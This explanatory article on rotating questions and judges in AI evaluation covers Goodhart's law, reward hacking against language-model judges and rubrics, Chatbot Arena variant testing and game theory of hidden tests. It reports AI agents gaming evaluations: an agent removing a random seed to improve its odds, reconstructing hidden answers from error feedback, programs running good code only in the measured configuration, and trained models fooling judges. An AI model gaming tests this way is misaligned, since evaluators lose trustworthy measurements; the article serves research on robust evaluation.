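# Rotating question banks and judge panels in AI evaluation

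## What does it mean to rotate questions and judges?

In AI evaluation, rotation means changing the test questions, or the judges who mark the answers, between rounds of testing. Evaluators do this because AI systems, and the companies that build them, adapt to repeated tests.

Suppose a developer submits a new version of its model every month to a test that always uses the same 200 questions and the same judge. The model scores 60 out of 100 in January and 74 in June. It may have become better at the work the test is meant to measure. It may have learned these particular questions, because someone put them in the training data or because months of scores revealed the right answers. Or the developer may have found out what this judge likes, such as long answers or a certain vocabulary, and trained the model to produce it. All of this can happen at once, and nobody can tell from the score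 alone how much each contributed.

Changing the questions and the judge one at a time separates their effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the June model scores 70 on 200 new questions of the same kind under the same judge, and 65 when a different judge marks those new answers, while the January model scores 60 every time. Remembered questions then account for 4 points of the June model's original 14-point lead, and the first judge's taste accounts for 5. Some of the remaining 5 may also come from taste, since the second judge may share the first one's. Those 5 points are also small compared with the sampling error. If every answer is marked simply right or wrong, a score near 70 on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3.2 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 4.6. A single change of questions therefore could not reliably detect a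 4-point effect.

### Agents, evaluators and judges

The agent is the party that can adapt to the scoring, which may be a model in training, a program that rewrites prompts, or the company developing the model. The evaluator chooses the questions and the judges, and publishes or uses the scores.

A multiple-choice test needs only an answer key, but open-ended tasks need a judge. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, defines open-ended tasks as those with many possible correct responses. A judge is a person or, increasingly, a language model that scores the answers, usually with a rubric, which is a list of criteria. In *LLJ Cards*, a set of guidelines for using language models as judges, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) point out that the criteria are only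 a proxy for the concept the evaluator cares about and may miss parts of it. A judge panel is several judges who combine their scores or divide the answers among themselves.

The evaluator assembles each round's test from a question bank, and the set of questions in one round is called a form. In educational testing, where forms have long been used, the National Council on Measurement in Education's *Assessment Glossary* reserves "alternate forms" for interchangeable versions, which measure the same things in the same ways and follow the same specifications. Anchor questions, which appear on more than one form, allow the evaluator to put scores from different forms on one scale.

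*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three of the ways an agent can raise its score. Training on the score changes the model's weights so that whatever scored well becomes more likely in later answers. With selection, the model stays the same, and the agent produces many answers, or many versions of the system, and keeps the one that scores best. Selection can find a rare answer, but not one the model would never have given. Prompt rewriting changes the instructions, examples or notes that accompany every later input. Anyone can read the new text, but its effects are harder to predict. In one production system, a rewritten prompt raised the share of explanations that passed a judge from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects, its actual task, did not change.

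None of these routes requires an agent to understand the judge's weakness. Keeping whatever scores well is enough.

### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In AI evaluation, the pattern is the link between an agent's ability and its proxy score, which is the score the agent is optimising. Checking whether the link still holds requires a reference score that the agent has not optimised, which can come from an answer key, a stronger judge or people. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits the law into four mechanisms, and rotation is much more relevant to some than to others.

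Regressional Goodhart means that selecting for a high proxy score also selects for luck. If a developer enters ten equally good versions of its model in the 200-question test, and their errors are independent, the best score will average about 5 points above their true level (the expected maximum of ten normal draws is 1.54 standard errors above the mean). *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents the effect on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models by people's votes. In simulation, testing ten private variants raised the best score by about 100 points on the Arena's scale, and experiments on the live site showed that submitting identical models more than once can also bring an advantage. Retesting the winner on a new form corrects the inflated score, because the winner's luck does not carry over. Luck still helps decide which version wins, and Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no inexact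 measure can avoid this.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship fails at extreme values, outside the range where anyone observed it. Wahi gives a toy example with five possible answers. The scorer ranks the three most common correctly but gives its top mark to an answer that is worth 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and turns up once in 200 tries. True quality rises from 0.31 for a single answer to a peak of about 0.68 for the top-scored of eight. It falls to 0.1 for the top-scored of several thousand, because a batch that large almost always includes the rare bad answer. New questions would not fix this if the scorer made the same mistake on them, but a new scorer would, provided it did not also give its top mark to the bad answer.

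Causal Goodhart occurs when optimisation targets something that correlates with quality but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a learned scorer may give longer answers higher scores, and optimisation then produces longer answers that are no better. Here too, changing the judge helps only if the new one has not learned the same shortcut.

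The variants described so far can arise when a sincere developer is misled by its own metric. Adversarial Goodhart involves an agent whose goal differs from the evaluator's. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the agent chooses what to select for after seeing which metric the evaluator will use. Rotation aims to disrupt this order, since a developer cannot train on next month's questions if nobody has written them yet. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set this variant aside because the models it studied were too weak for such strategies. That reason no longer holds, since *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work for long stretches with feedback, records an agent that removed a fixed random seed from its program after recognising that more variance improved its chances of a favourable evaluation.

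### What an agent can fit

The narrowest form of overfitting is to particular questions. One agent in *EdgeBench*'s development trials scored 301.5 on a control task with the evaluator's random seed, but averaged about 12 over 100 local episodes. The seed was in effect the question. In response, *EdgeBench* tests such tasks on hidden sets of several seeds.

Agents can also adapt to a type of task, which is harder to detect and to object to. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. With the same amount of training computation, models from after November 2023 scored 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The lead disappeared after the researchers gave every model the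 same extra practice, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. On two other tests, the newer models led only after the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format, which suggests the lead came more from practice with the format than from memory of the content.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not regard such training as malpractice, and practice in multiple choice does make a model better at multiple choice. But readers go wrong when they take the score as a measure of general knowledge, or use it to compare models that have had different amounts of practice. A fresh set of multiple-choice questions would not change the newer models' lead.

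Finally, an agent can fit a judge's preferences, as the rewritten prompt in Wahi's example did. New questions do not reveal this, because the same phrasing habit earns the same reward on all of them. A new judge on the old questions may reveal it, but will not detect an agent that has memorised good answers. Wahi concludes that independent questions and independent judges address different problems, and that an evaluator should state which it has.

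### Redrawing and replacing

Rotation covers two operations that are easy to confuse. Redrawing means choosing questions or judges again, at random or in turn, from an unchanged pool. Replacing means retiring questions or judges from the pool and adding new ones.

*LLMEval-Fair* (2025), a long-running comparison of language models, draws a new set of 1,000 questions from a private bank for each model. Each set has about 100 questions in each of ten disciplines, with question types and sub-disciplines in fixed proportions. The draw is unpredictable, but these quotas keep the sets roughly similar.

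Redrawing does not control exposure, however, which is how often a question or judge has been used and so how much agents can have learned about it. If a random form of 200 questions is drawn each month from a bank of 2,000, a given question has a 0.9 probability of being left off any one form, and a probability of 0.9<sup>12</sup>, or 0.28, of being left off twelve in a row. An agent that saw every form and forgot nothing would know 72% of the bank after a year and could expect to recognise about 144 of the next 200 questions, so random drawing from a bank of this size would protect against such an agent only for months.

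*The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) uses rotation to mean replacing benchmarks. The index estimates how much industries and firms stand to gain from AI, and its score is based partly on a basket of public benchmarks. Under its "Evaluator Rotation Protocol", any benchmark on which the five leading models average more than 90% is replaced at the next annual cycle. The replacement must differ from the benchmarks already in the basket, and the old and new baskets overlap for 90 days to keep the index continuous. The protocol doesn't change any judges, despite its name. Its threshold can also miss gaming, because a benchmark stays in the basket if developers have gamed its scores from 60% to 80%.

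How much a replacement achieves depends on how different it is from what it replaces. A new question of the same kind prevents a model from relying on memorized answers, but the model still benefits from practice with the format. In *Strategic Evaluation*, a theory of unpredictable tests, Truong, Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish between benchmarks that keep drawing new tasks from the same distribution and those that extend the distribution to capabilities the evaluator had left out.

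The operations are similar for judges. An evaluator can redraw by randomly assigning each answer to one of the same five judges every month, or it can replace one of the five with a different model.

Keeping a test secret is different from rotating its questions or judges. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, argues for hiding a benchmark's content (its questions, answer keys and scoring rules) while publishing its design (what it is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so). The paper also notes that an evaluator who tests a model through a company's interface has to send the full question, which the company can log. A secret test that never changes therefore becomes a little less secret each time it is used this way.

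Scores can also reveal hidden answers. In another *EdgeBench* task, the correct values were hidden, but the agent received the absolute error for every case after each submission. If an agent guesses 10 for a single hidden number and the error is 3, the number must be 7 or 13, and one more guess shows which. The agent treated the errors as equations and reconstructed the hidden values over more than 400 submissions. The developers' general remedies for such leaks included less detailed feedback, a cap on submissions and waiting times between them. These measures slow the leak, but replacing the hidden values would have made the reconstructed ones useless.

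A panel of several judges does not rotate if its members stay the same. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), which tested whether attackers could get the two models to give harmful answers, had five judge models from five vendors re-examine every apparent success, and counted only those that at least four confirmed. The same five judged both models in every round. Requiring four votes protects against one judge's blind spot, and keeping the same judges was an advantage in this study because differences between the models could not come from differences between judges. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends using the same graders throughout for this reason. But a developer that trains against the same five judges for a year can learn their shared errors, the mistakes that several judges make on the same answers,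 and a vote among the five will not catch those.

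## How do agents come to fit a particular judge?

The usual way to train a language model on a judge's scores is reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each question in a batch, and the judge scores them. A training program then adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely. The adjusted model answers the next batch, and the process repeats, often for hundreds of steps.

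Training rewards an answer that the judge accepts by mistake just as it rewards a correct one. Suppose the model writes eight wrong answers to a hard question, and the judge accepts one because it is fluent and confident. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common training method, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The accepted answer then counts for about +2.5 and each of the others for about −0.35, so the model moves towards whatever set the accepted answer apart. If the judge had accepted six of the eight, each of those six would have counted for only about +0.5. A mistaken acceptance therefore changes the model more on a hard question, where the judge accepts few other answers.

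Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied which of a judge's weaknesses a model exploits first. Training can reinforce a flawed kind of answer only if the model writes it and the judge accepts it, so they multiplied the two rates. For example (the flaws and rates are invented), if a model writes 256 answers per step and 4% have a flaw that the judge overlooks 30% of the time, that flaw earns about three rewards per step. A flaw that the judge overlooks 90% of the time but that appears in only 0.5% of answers earns about one. The model should exploit the more common flaw first, even though the judge is much better at spotting it.

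Of the study's 36 main training runs, 12 ended with the model exploiting a flaw, and in all 12 the first flaw exploited was the one with the highest product. The judge's error rate alone predicted that flaw in only six. Inspecting a judge is therefore not enough to predict how an agent will fit it, since an agent with different habits may find a different weakness. When the researchers blocked one flaw by rule in four further runs, the model exploited another.

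These results concern the order in which a model finds flaws more than how often it finds them unaided. The researchers had planted the flawed answers in the model's earlier training, because only 19 of the original model's 174,760 answers were flawed in these ways. Without planting, they saw no exploitation within 300 steps.

### The rise and fall of true quality

Early in training, fitting the judge and improving at the task can go together. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, three OpenAI researchers measured when the two diverge. Because human ratings would have cost too much, they used a large scoring model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller models to imitate its scores, optimised a language model against one of these, and tracked how the large model scored the results. The large model's score, which stood for true quality, rose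 at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising. This happened both with reinforcement learning and with selecting the highest-scoring of several outputs.

For selection, a simple curve fitted the change in true quality:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the model's ordinary ones, and α and β are constants that depend on the small scorer. The gain peaks at *d* = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance. If it peaked at the best of 16 answers, for example, it would disappear at about the best of 4,200. The researchers chose the formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

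Among the small scorers, larger ones and those trained on more comparisons allowed more true improvement. The proxy score looks the same before and after the peak in true improvement, so only a reference score can show when an agent should stop.

### Small models against frozen judges

The 2022 experiment used scorers trained on preferences. Many developers now ask a general language model whether an answer is right, and *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) measured how quickly models learn to fool such judges. The agents were two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on school mathematics problems. They were matched with eight judges from several model families in 12 agent-judge pairings, with two to four runs per pairing. Each judge saw the problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer, and its confidence that the solution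 was correct served as the reward. The judges' weights stayed frozen.

Judges differ in how many wrong answers they accept at the start, so Wang used a measure that accounts for this. He set each judge's pass mark so that it accepted 80% of correct answers at the start, and recorded the share of wrong answers that also passed. The "fooled fraction" is the rise in that share, divided by the largest rise possible. It is 0 when the judge accepts no more wrong answers than at the start, and 1 when it accepts them all. Against the 0.5B model, the 1.5B judge accepted 45% of wrong answers at the start and about 99% late in training, which gives a fooled fraction of 0.98.

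Wang measured the 0.5B model's acceptance and accuracy at the start of training and after 150 steps, as shares of its answers to 200 problems outside the training set.

| Judge | Judge's acceptance | True accuracy | Steps until fooled fraction reached 0.3 | Fooled fraction, steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 0.09 | 14 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.33 → 0.25 | 17 | 0.82 |
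| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 49 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3B | 0.60 → 0.91 | 0.33 → 0.11 | 19 | 0.83 |
| Llama 8B | 0.60 → 0.88 | 0.33 → 0.30 | 23 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 0.02 | 13 | 0.99 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.59 → 0.94 | 0.33 → 0.21 | 17 | 0.85 |

By the end, the 1.5B judge accepted all of the model's answers, though fewer than one in ten were correct. Wrong answers took longer to get past the 7B Qwen judge, and fewer did, but accuracy did not improve under that judge either. Unlike in the 2022 curve, accuracy did not clearly rise before it fell. Average accuracy never rose more than 4 points above its starting level in any of the 12 pairings, and 4 points is about the size of the sampling error.

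To test whether the judge caused the failure, Wang repeated the training with the answer key in place of the judge. The 1.5B model then gained 5.4 points, so the judge's errors had limited its progress. The 0.5B model made no detectable gain even with the key, but it finished at 0.32 rather than 0.09. The weak judge therefore explains the smaller model's collapse but not its lack of improvement.

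The wrong answers that the judges accepted were mostly fluently written solutions with ordinary mistakes. In one, the 1.5B model correctly calculated that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepted it. A judge from another model family also accepted some of these wrong answers.

Accuracy measured during training would have been misleading. With the 3B judge, the share of correct answers among the 0.5B model's training samples rose from 0.24 to 0.39 within 40 steps. But these were random samples, which are usually worse than the model's most likely answer. When Wang checked at step 50, the samples had moved closer to the most likely answer, which was correct no more often than before.

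It is still unclear what determines how quickly an agent learns to fool a judge. One theory is that a judge lasts longer the further its ability exceeds the agent's. One comparison goes against this theory. The 3B judge was further ahead of the 0.5B model than the 7B judge was of the 1.5B model, but its fooled fraction reached 0.3 after 17 steps, compared with 45 for the 7B judge. Across all 12 pairings, however, Wang could not separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge's quality. Judges that were initially better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones were fooled less deeply (a rank correlation of −0.69), but it was too uncertain whether they were also fooled later. Size is a poor guide across model families, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended with fooled fractions of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

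These results come from one kind of task. The agents were far smaller than current commercial models, and the judges answered yes or no without reasoning first. Wang also left out the common penalty for drifting far from the starting model. The step counts therefore don't show how long a much larger judge will last.

Showing the judge the correct answer does not necessarily prevent the collapse. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a 0.5B model on the same collection of problems with a 1.5B judge that could see the answer, and true performance still collapsed. True performance improved when they kept the same judge but changed the training to steer the model away from sharp peaks, where a small change in the answer would change its score a great deal. They expect the judge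 to be less accurate at those peaks.

### Checking a training judge against a panel

Open-ended questions have no answer key like those in mathematics, so the nearest substitute is a better judge that the agent has not trained against. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, from three different companies, as reference judges. The study trained a model with 7 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. A single training judge decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. The three reference judges marked the same answers with the same rubrics, but their marks were not used in training.

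The researchers compared two training judges. The weak one, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the majority on 92% of each.

The exploitation rate, measured every 25 training steps, is the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three reference judges considered unmet. If the training judge newly credits 100 equally weighted criteria and the reference judges unanimously reject 65, the rate is 65%. Under the weak training judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong one, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not climb. The true rates may be higher, because a criterion was not counted as exploited if even one reference judge accepted it.

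A better judge slowed the exploitation but didn't end it. A larger agent made little difference. With models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the medical rate under the weak judge again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained under the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, the same rise and fall as in the 2022 experiment. The model trained under the strong judge was still improving at its last check. The weak judge's own score kept rising almost to the end, so it did not reveal the decline.

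The two judges made the same types of mistake in nearly the same proportions, although the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, credited claims that the answer implied but never stated, or accepted something that was only roughly on topic. Replacing one judge with another might therefore reduce the number of mistakes without changing the types an agent could exploit.

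Mahmoud and colleagues also found a weakness that changing the judge would not fix, because it came from the rubrics. Even when a model had been trained under the strong judge, strong judges using the rubrics preferred its answers to the original model's, while strong judges without the rubrics preferred the original's. Training had made the answers more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

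Three frontier judges are expensive to run at every checkpoint, so the team also tried a signal that needs no judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then calculated how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. The gap between the answers' likelihoods with and without the rubric shrinks as the model absorbs the rubric's criteria. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak score. A developer could use this to decide when to stop training, though it doesn't detect faults that the rubric leaves out.

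### A prompt optimiser and a favourite vocabulary

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that reviewed contract clauses for breaches of company policy and gave a reason for each finding. A judge model compared that reason with one written by a human reviewer, while a second model, the optimiser, rewrote the system's instructions to raise the pass rate. The rewritten prompt raised it from 23.1% to 80.0%.

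The judge was too strict about wording. It gave certain terms a lot of weight and had failed at least one sound explanation because a standard phrase was missing. The optimiser's new instructions made every explanation open with a fixed preamble full of those terms, though nothing in the record of earlier rewrites had suggested them. Including those terms was an easier way to pass than finding defects more precisely.

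These results come from one team's report on its own systems. Most of the compliance test sets had fewer than 20 cases, and the pass rates come from single runs. Rerunning an unchanged test usually changed the result by at most one case, so the jump is too large to be noise, but its exact size is unreliable.

An evaluator could try to repair such a judge instead of replacing it. Wahi tried this with a different judge, which rated code quality. Four rounds of rewriting its rubric and instructions did not improve exact agreement with the reference ratings, which went from 46.3% to 42.6%. Making the judge give its reasons before its score raised agreement to 51.9%. But the repaired judge had partly fitted the cases it was tested on, as it agreed with 80% of the ratings in the 15 cases used for tuning. Most of the reference ratings also came from a model, since people had rated only 15 of the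 54 code directories.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Selection can also fit agents to a judge, even one made up of thousands of people. On Chatbot Arena, since renamed LMArena and then Arena, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The questions and voters change constantly, which should make it hard to fit a model to the site.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reported in April 2025 that some developers tested many versions of a model privately and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 private variants on the site before releasing Llama 4. In the first three months of that year, Google had 10 and Amazon had 7, according to The Decoder. The paper argued that this practice inflates scores, citing its simulation in which testing ten variants produced a gain of about 100 points.

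Arena replied that the simulation had nothing to do with its data, because the researchers had chosen the spread of scores themselves. It estimated that a developer who tested 50 variants with 3,000 votes would gain about 11 points, and that this gain would disappear as new votes came in. It also said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer.

A rough calculation supports Arena on the question of luck. With evenly matched opponents, 3,000 votes leave a standard error of about 6 points, so the luckiest of ten equally good variants would score about 10 points too high, and the luckiest of 50 about 14. A gain of 100 points from ten variants would require a standard deviation of about 65 points, which chance alone cannot produce with so many votes. Arena's answer on identical submissions is weaker. It noted that two such entries scored 1069 and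 1054 with overlapping margins of error. That difference is ordinary noise, but a developer who keeps the higher score still benefits from it.

If variants really differ by 65 points, the gap mostly reflects how much voters like them, and new votes will not remove the winner's advantage. Arena considers it the site's job to help developers find their best model in this way. The objection is that voters may like something other than quality, and Llama 4 is the best evidence for it. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The ordinary version scored much lower when it joined the ranking, The Decoder reported. A constant supply of new voters did not prevent the customized model from scoring well, because they came from the same population and presumably shared the same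 tastes. Like a redraw from an unchanged pool, new voters correct for a lucky sample of votes but not for a model built to please the population they come from.

Developers can also train on what the Arena's visitors write. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena fairly objected that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and a language model as its judge, so the experiment does not show how much the same training would change a model's results in the human vote. It does show that training on one site's questions can more than double a model's win rate under a fixed judge.

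Both sides had commercial interests. The paper discloses that many of its authors worked at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the site. Arena sells evaluations to developers, a service that reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, according to Constantin (2026), *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. In May, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) treated a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in, but only if the developer had tested more than ten variants at once. In September the site extended this to every model that had been tested anonymously, using a "preliminary" label announced in LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025). Developers who want a score published before a model's general release must now also confirm in writing that they will release the model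 that was tested, which directly addresses the Llama 4 case.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the policy in force in late October 2026, still allows developers to test several private variants of a model, with results reported only to the developer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had recommended publishing every score and setting a fixed limit on variants, such as three at a time. The new labels address the effect of luck on scores, which fresh votes would have removed anyway, but a developer can still use private tests to learn what voters like.

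Arena now also ranks agents using signals other than votes. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the agent ranking it launched in June uses signals from real sessions, such as file downloads, retries and signs of disapproval. A model that only writes pleasing answers should gain less from these signals than from votes. In October, however, Arena began using a language model to judge one of them, which tracks failed computer commands, so developers can now fit their agents to that judge too.

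## Why would an unpredictable evaluation change what developers work on?

A developer cannot improve every ability at once, so if it knows what a test covers, it can work on those abilities and neglect the others. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace the idea of hiding a test's content to Jeremy Bentham. He argued in 1830 that civil service candidates should not know which part of the field an exam would cover, because this would make "aptitude of equal necessity in relation to every part". In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong and colleagues apply the idea to AI developers, using a game between one evaluator and one developer.

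### The one-round game

A task in this game can be anything that gives a model a score, but is easiest to think of as a kind of work, such as coding or translation. The score is the model's true performance at that work, so memorised answers don't affect it. The game is about which kinds of work the developer chooses to improve.

The universe of tasks is everything society needs a model to do, with each task weighted by how often it comes up. The evaluator wants the model to have a high weighted average score over the whole universe, but knows only some of the tasks in it. The developer also knows only some, possibly including tasks the evaluator has never thought of, and there are other tasks that neither of them knows about.

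The evaluator first announces how it will choose tasks and calculate the score. The developer then chooses a model. Finally, the evaluator chooses the tasks, runs the model on them and publishes the score. The developer's payoff is that score, while the evaluator's is the model's weighted average score over the universe of tasks, including those the evaluator cannot test.

If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer builds the model that scores best on the list, because nothing else affects its payoff. Truong and colleagues prove that whenever the evaluator's knowledge is incomplete, there is some possible case in which this model falls short of the best possible one. The proof takes a model that is not the best on the published list and adds an untested task at which it is so good that it becomes the best overall, though the developer still has no reason to build it.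 This shows that a published list can fail, but not that every published list does harm. Little may be lost if practice on the listed tasks also improves performance on the others.

Evidence on how much developers neglect untested work is mixed. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) describes an experiment in which three leading models repeatedly revised programs, and a simple search loop selected among the revisions by their measured performance. Some programs checked whether they were running in the measured configuration, then ran finely tuned code if they were and slow or wrong code if they were not. Across two domains, 30% of the wins in the measured configuration did not carry over to a configuration the models had no measurements for, although nobody had prompted the models to game the test.

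*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' estimated capabilities on benchmarks for which a leading developer had publicly reported a score with those on benchmarks for which none had. The estimates were only 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, and the difference was not statistically significant. But developers can train for a public benchmark without reporting the result, and this kind of comparison cannot cover work that nobody tests.

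### Drawing one hidden task

If the evaluator keeps its list of tasks secret, draws one at random and publishes the model's score on it, the developer has to guess what might be on the list. Its best choice is the model with the highest average score, weighting each task by how likely it thinks the task is to be on the list. Neglecting any task it thinks might come up now lowers the expected score, whereas a developer that knew the list could neglect every other task without affecting the score.

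Truong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much society can lose under this scheme:

loss ≤ 4B · TV(μ, π)

The loss is how far the developer's model falls below the best possible weighted average. B is the most that the choice of model can change the score on any one task. μ is society's weights on the tasks, and π is the developer's beliefs about which task will come up. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of weights. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The developer's model scores best under π, so it can fall short under μ only to the extent that the two differ.

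In an invented example, coding, mathematics, translation and medical advice matter equally. The developer has 100 units of effort, and spending *x* units on a task gives a score of 10√*x*, so each further unit adds less. The evaluator tests only coding and mathematics. If it publishes that list, the developer spends 50 units on each of the two and scores 71 on both, but averages only 35 across all four tasks. If the evaluator hides the list and the developer considers all four tasks equally likely to be tested, the developer spends 25 units on each. Its average rises to 50, the highest possible, while its published score falls from 71 to 50.

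| Believed chance of each task (coding, mathematics, translation, medical advice) | Effort on each | Average over the four tasks | Loss | Theorem's limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 0%, 0% | 50, 50, 0, 0 | 35.4 | 14.6 | 200 |
| 40%, 40%, 10%, 10% | 47, 47, 3, 3 | 42.9 | 7.1 | 120 |
| 30%, 30%, 20%, 20% | 35, 35, 15, 15 | 49.0 | 1.0 | 40 |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 |

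Even a suspicion that translation and medical advice might come up, at 10% each, removes half the loss. The theorem's limit is much less informative than the example. It guarantees only that the loss will not exceed 120 points, which is already certain because scores run from 0 to 100. In general, the limit is uninformative once the distance between the two sets of weights reaches a quarter.

In a single round, the benefit comes from keeping the task list secret, not from drawing tasks at random. Grading the model on every task in the secret list and averaging the results would give the same expected score with less noise. Drawing only a few tasks becomes useful over repeated rounds, because each round reveals some of the list.

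### What the developer must believe and know

In the example, the evaluator has no tests for translation or medical advice. The developer works on them only because it overestimates what the evaluator can test. If it learns what is on the list, from a leak or from the evaluator's earlier tests, it goes back to 50 units each on coding and mathematics, and secrecy no longer has any effect. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on beliefs that are not always measurable.

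A developer's beliefs about the evaluation can also be broad but wrong. If it expects mostly English tasks, it will neglect other languages, however uncertain it is about the details. A simulation by an overlapping team suggests that the evaluator's choice of hidden tasks also matters once developers start learning from their scores. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated six developers competing over 40 rounds, with benchmarks that gave more weight to reasoning and coding than users did. Hiding the benchmarks' questions and weights narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few, depending on which abilities the hidden weights favoured. The team presents the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not a forecast.

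The developer must also know about tasks that the evaluator doesn't. A developer that has never thought of medical advice as a separate skill cannot train for it, even if the list is hidden. Truong and colleagues think leading companies are often well informed, and point out that OpenAI has invested in its own benchmarks. A small company may not be as well informed. An evaluator that knows every task and its importance doesn't need secrecy, because it can publish the full list with the right weights.

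To see how much a developer's knowledge matters, Truong and colleagues used the answers of 48 AI models to MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice benchmark, to estimate eight underlying skills. They then simulated an evaluator whose tasks covered only four of them. With a published test, the outcome for society stayed limited by those four skills, however many tasks the evaluator published. With a hidden task, a simulated developer came close to the best possible outcome only if it both knew about most of the skills and had enough practice tasks. Halving the developer's worst-case shortfall takes about four times as many practice tasks. The simulated developer was built to follow the theory's decision rule, so the experiment cannot show whether real companies respond this way.

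### What if developers want to come first?

The theory assumes that developers maximise their expected score. Many may care more about ranking first, which can reverse the result. Suppose ten developers in the four-task example all spread their effort evenly. Each scores 50 whichever task is drawn, and each has a 10% chance of winning the tie. If one of them puts all its effort into coding, it scores 100 when coding is drawn and 0 otherwise. If all four tasks are equally likely, its expected score falls from 50 to 25, but its chance of coming first rises from 10% to 25%. Drawing a single task therefore encourages this gamble, while averaging over several tasks makes it less attractive.

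If the developer instead cares about how often it beats a given rival, specialising is a mistake, because it would beat an evenly trained rival only a quarter of the time. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) models several competing developers. It assumes that they maximise this expected win rate rather than their rank, and acknowledges that this is a simplification.

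The example also relies on diminishing returns. If every unit of effort added one point on any task, a developer that thought coding slightly more likely to be tested than the other tasks would put all its effort into coding. Society would lose nothing by the measure in Truong and colleagues' game, because the average over the four tasks would be 25 however the developer divided its effort. But that average would not satisfy an evaluator that needs a model to be adequate at every task.

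### When announcing the questions works better

Training costs nothing in the one-round game, so the developer always builds the best-scoring model it can, and secrecy affects only what it works on. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) considers people who may decide the effort isn't worth it, using drivers tempted to speed as a metaphor for students facing an exam.

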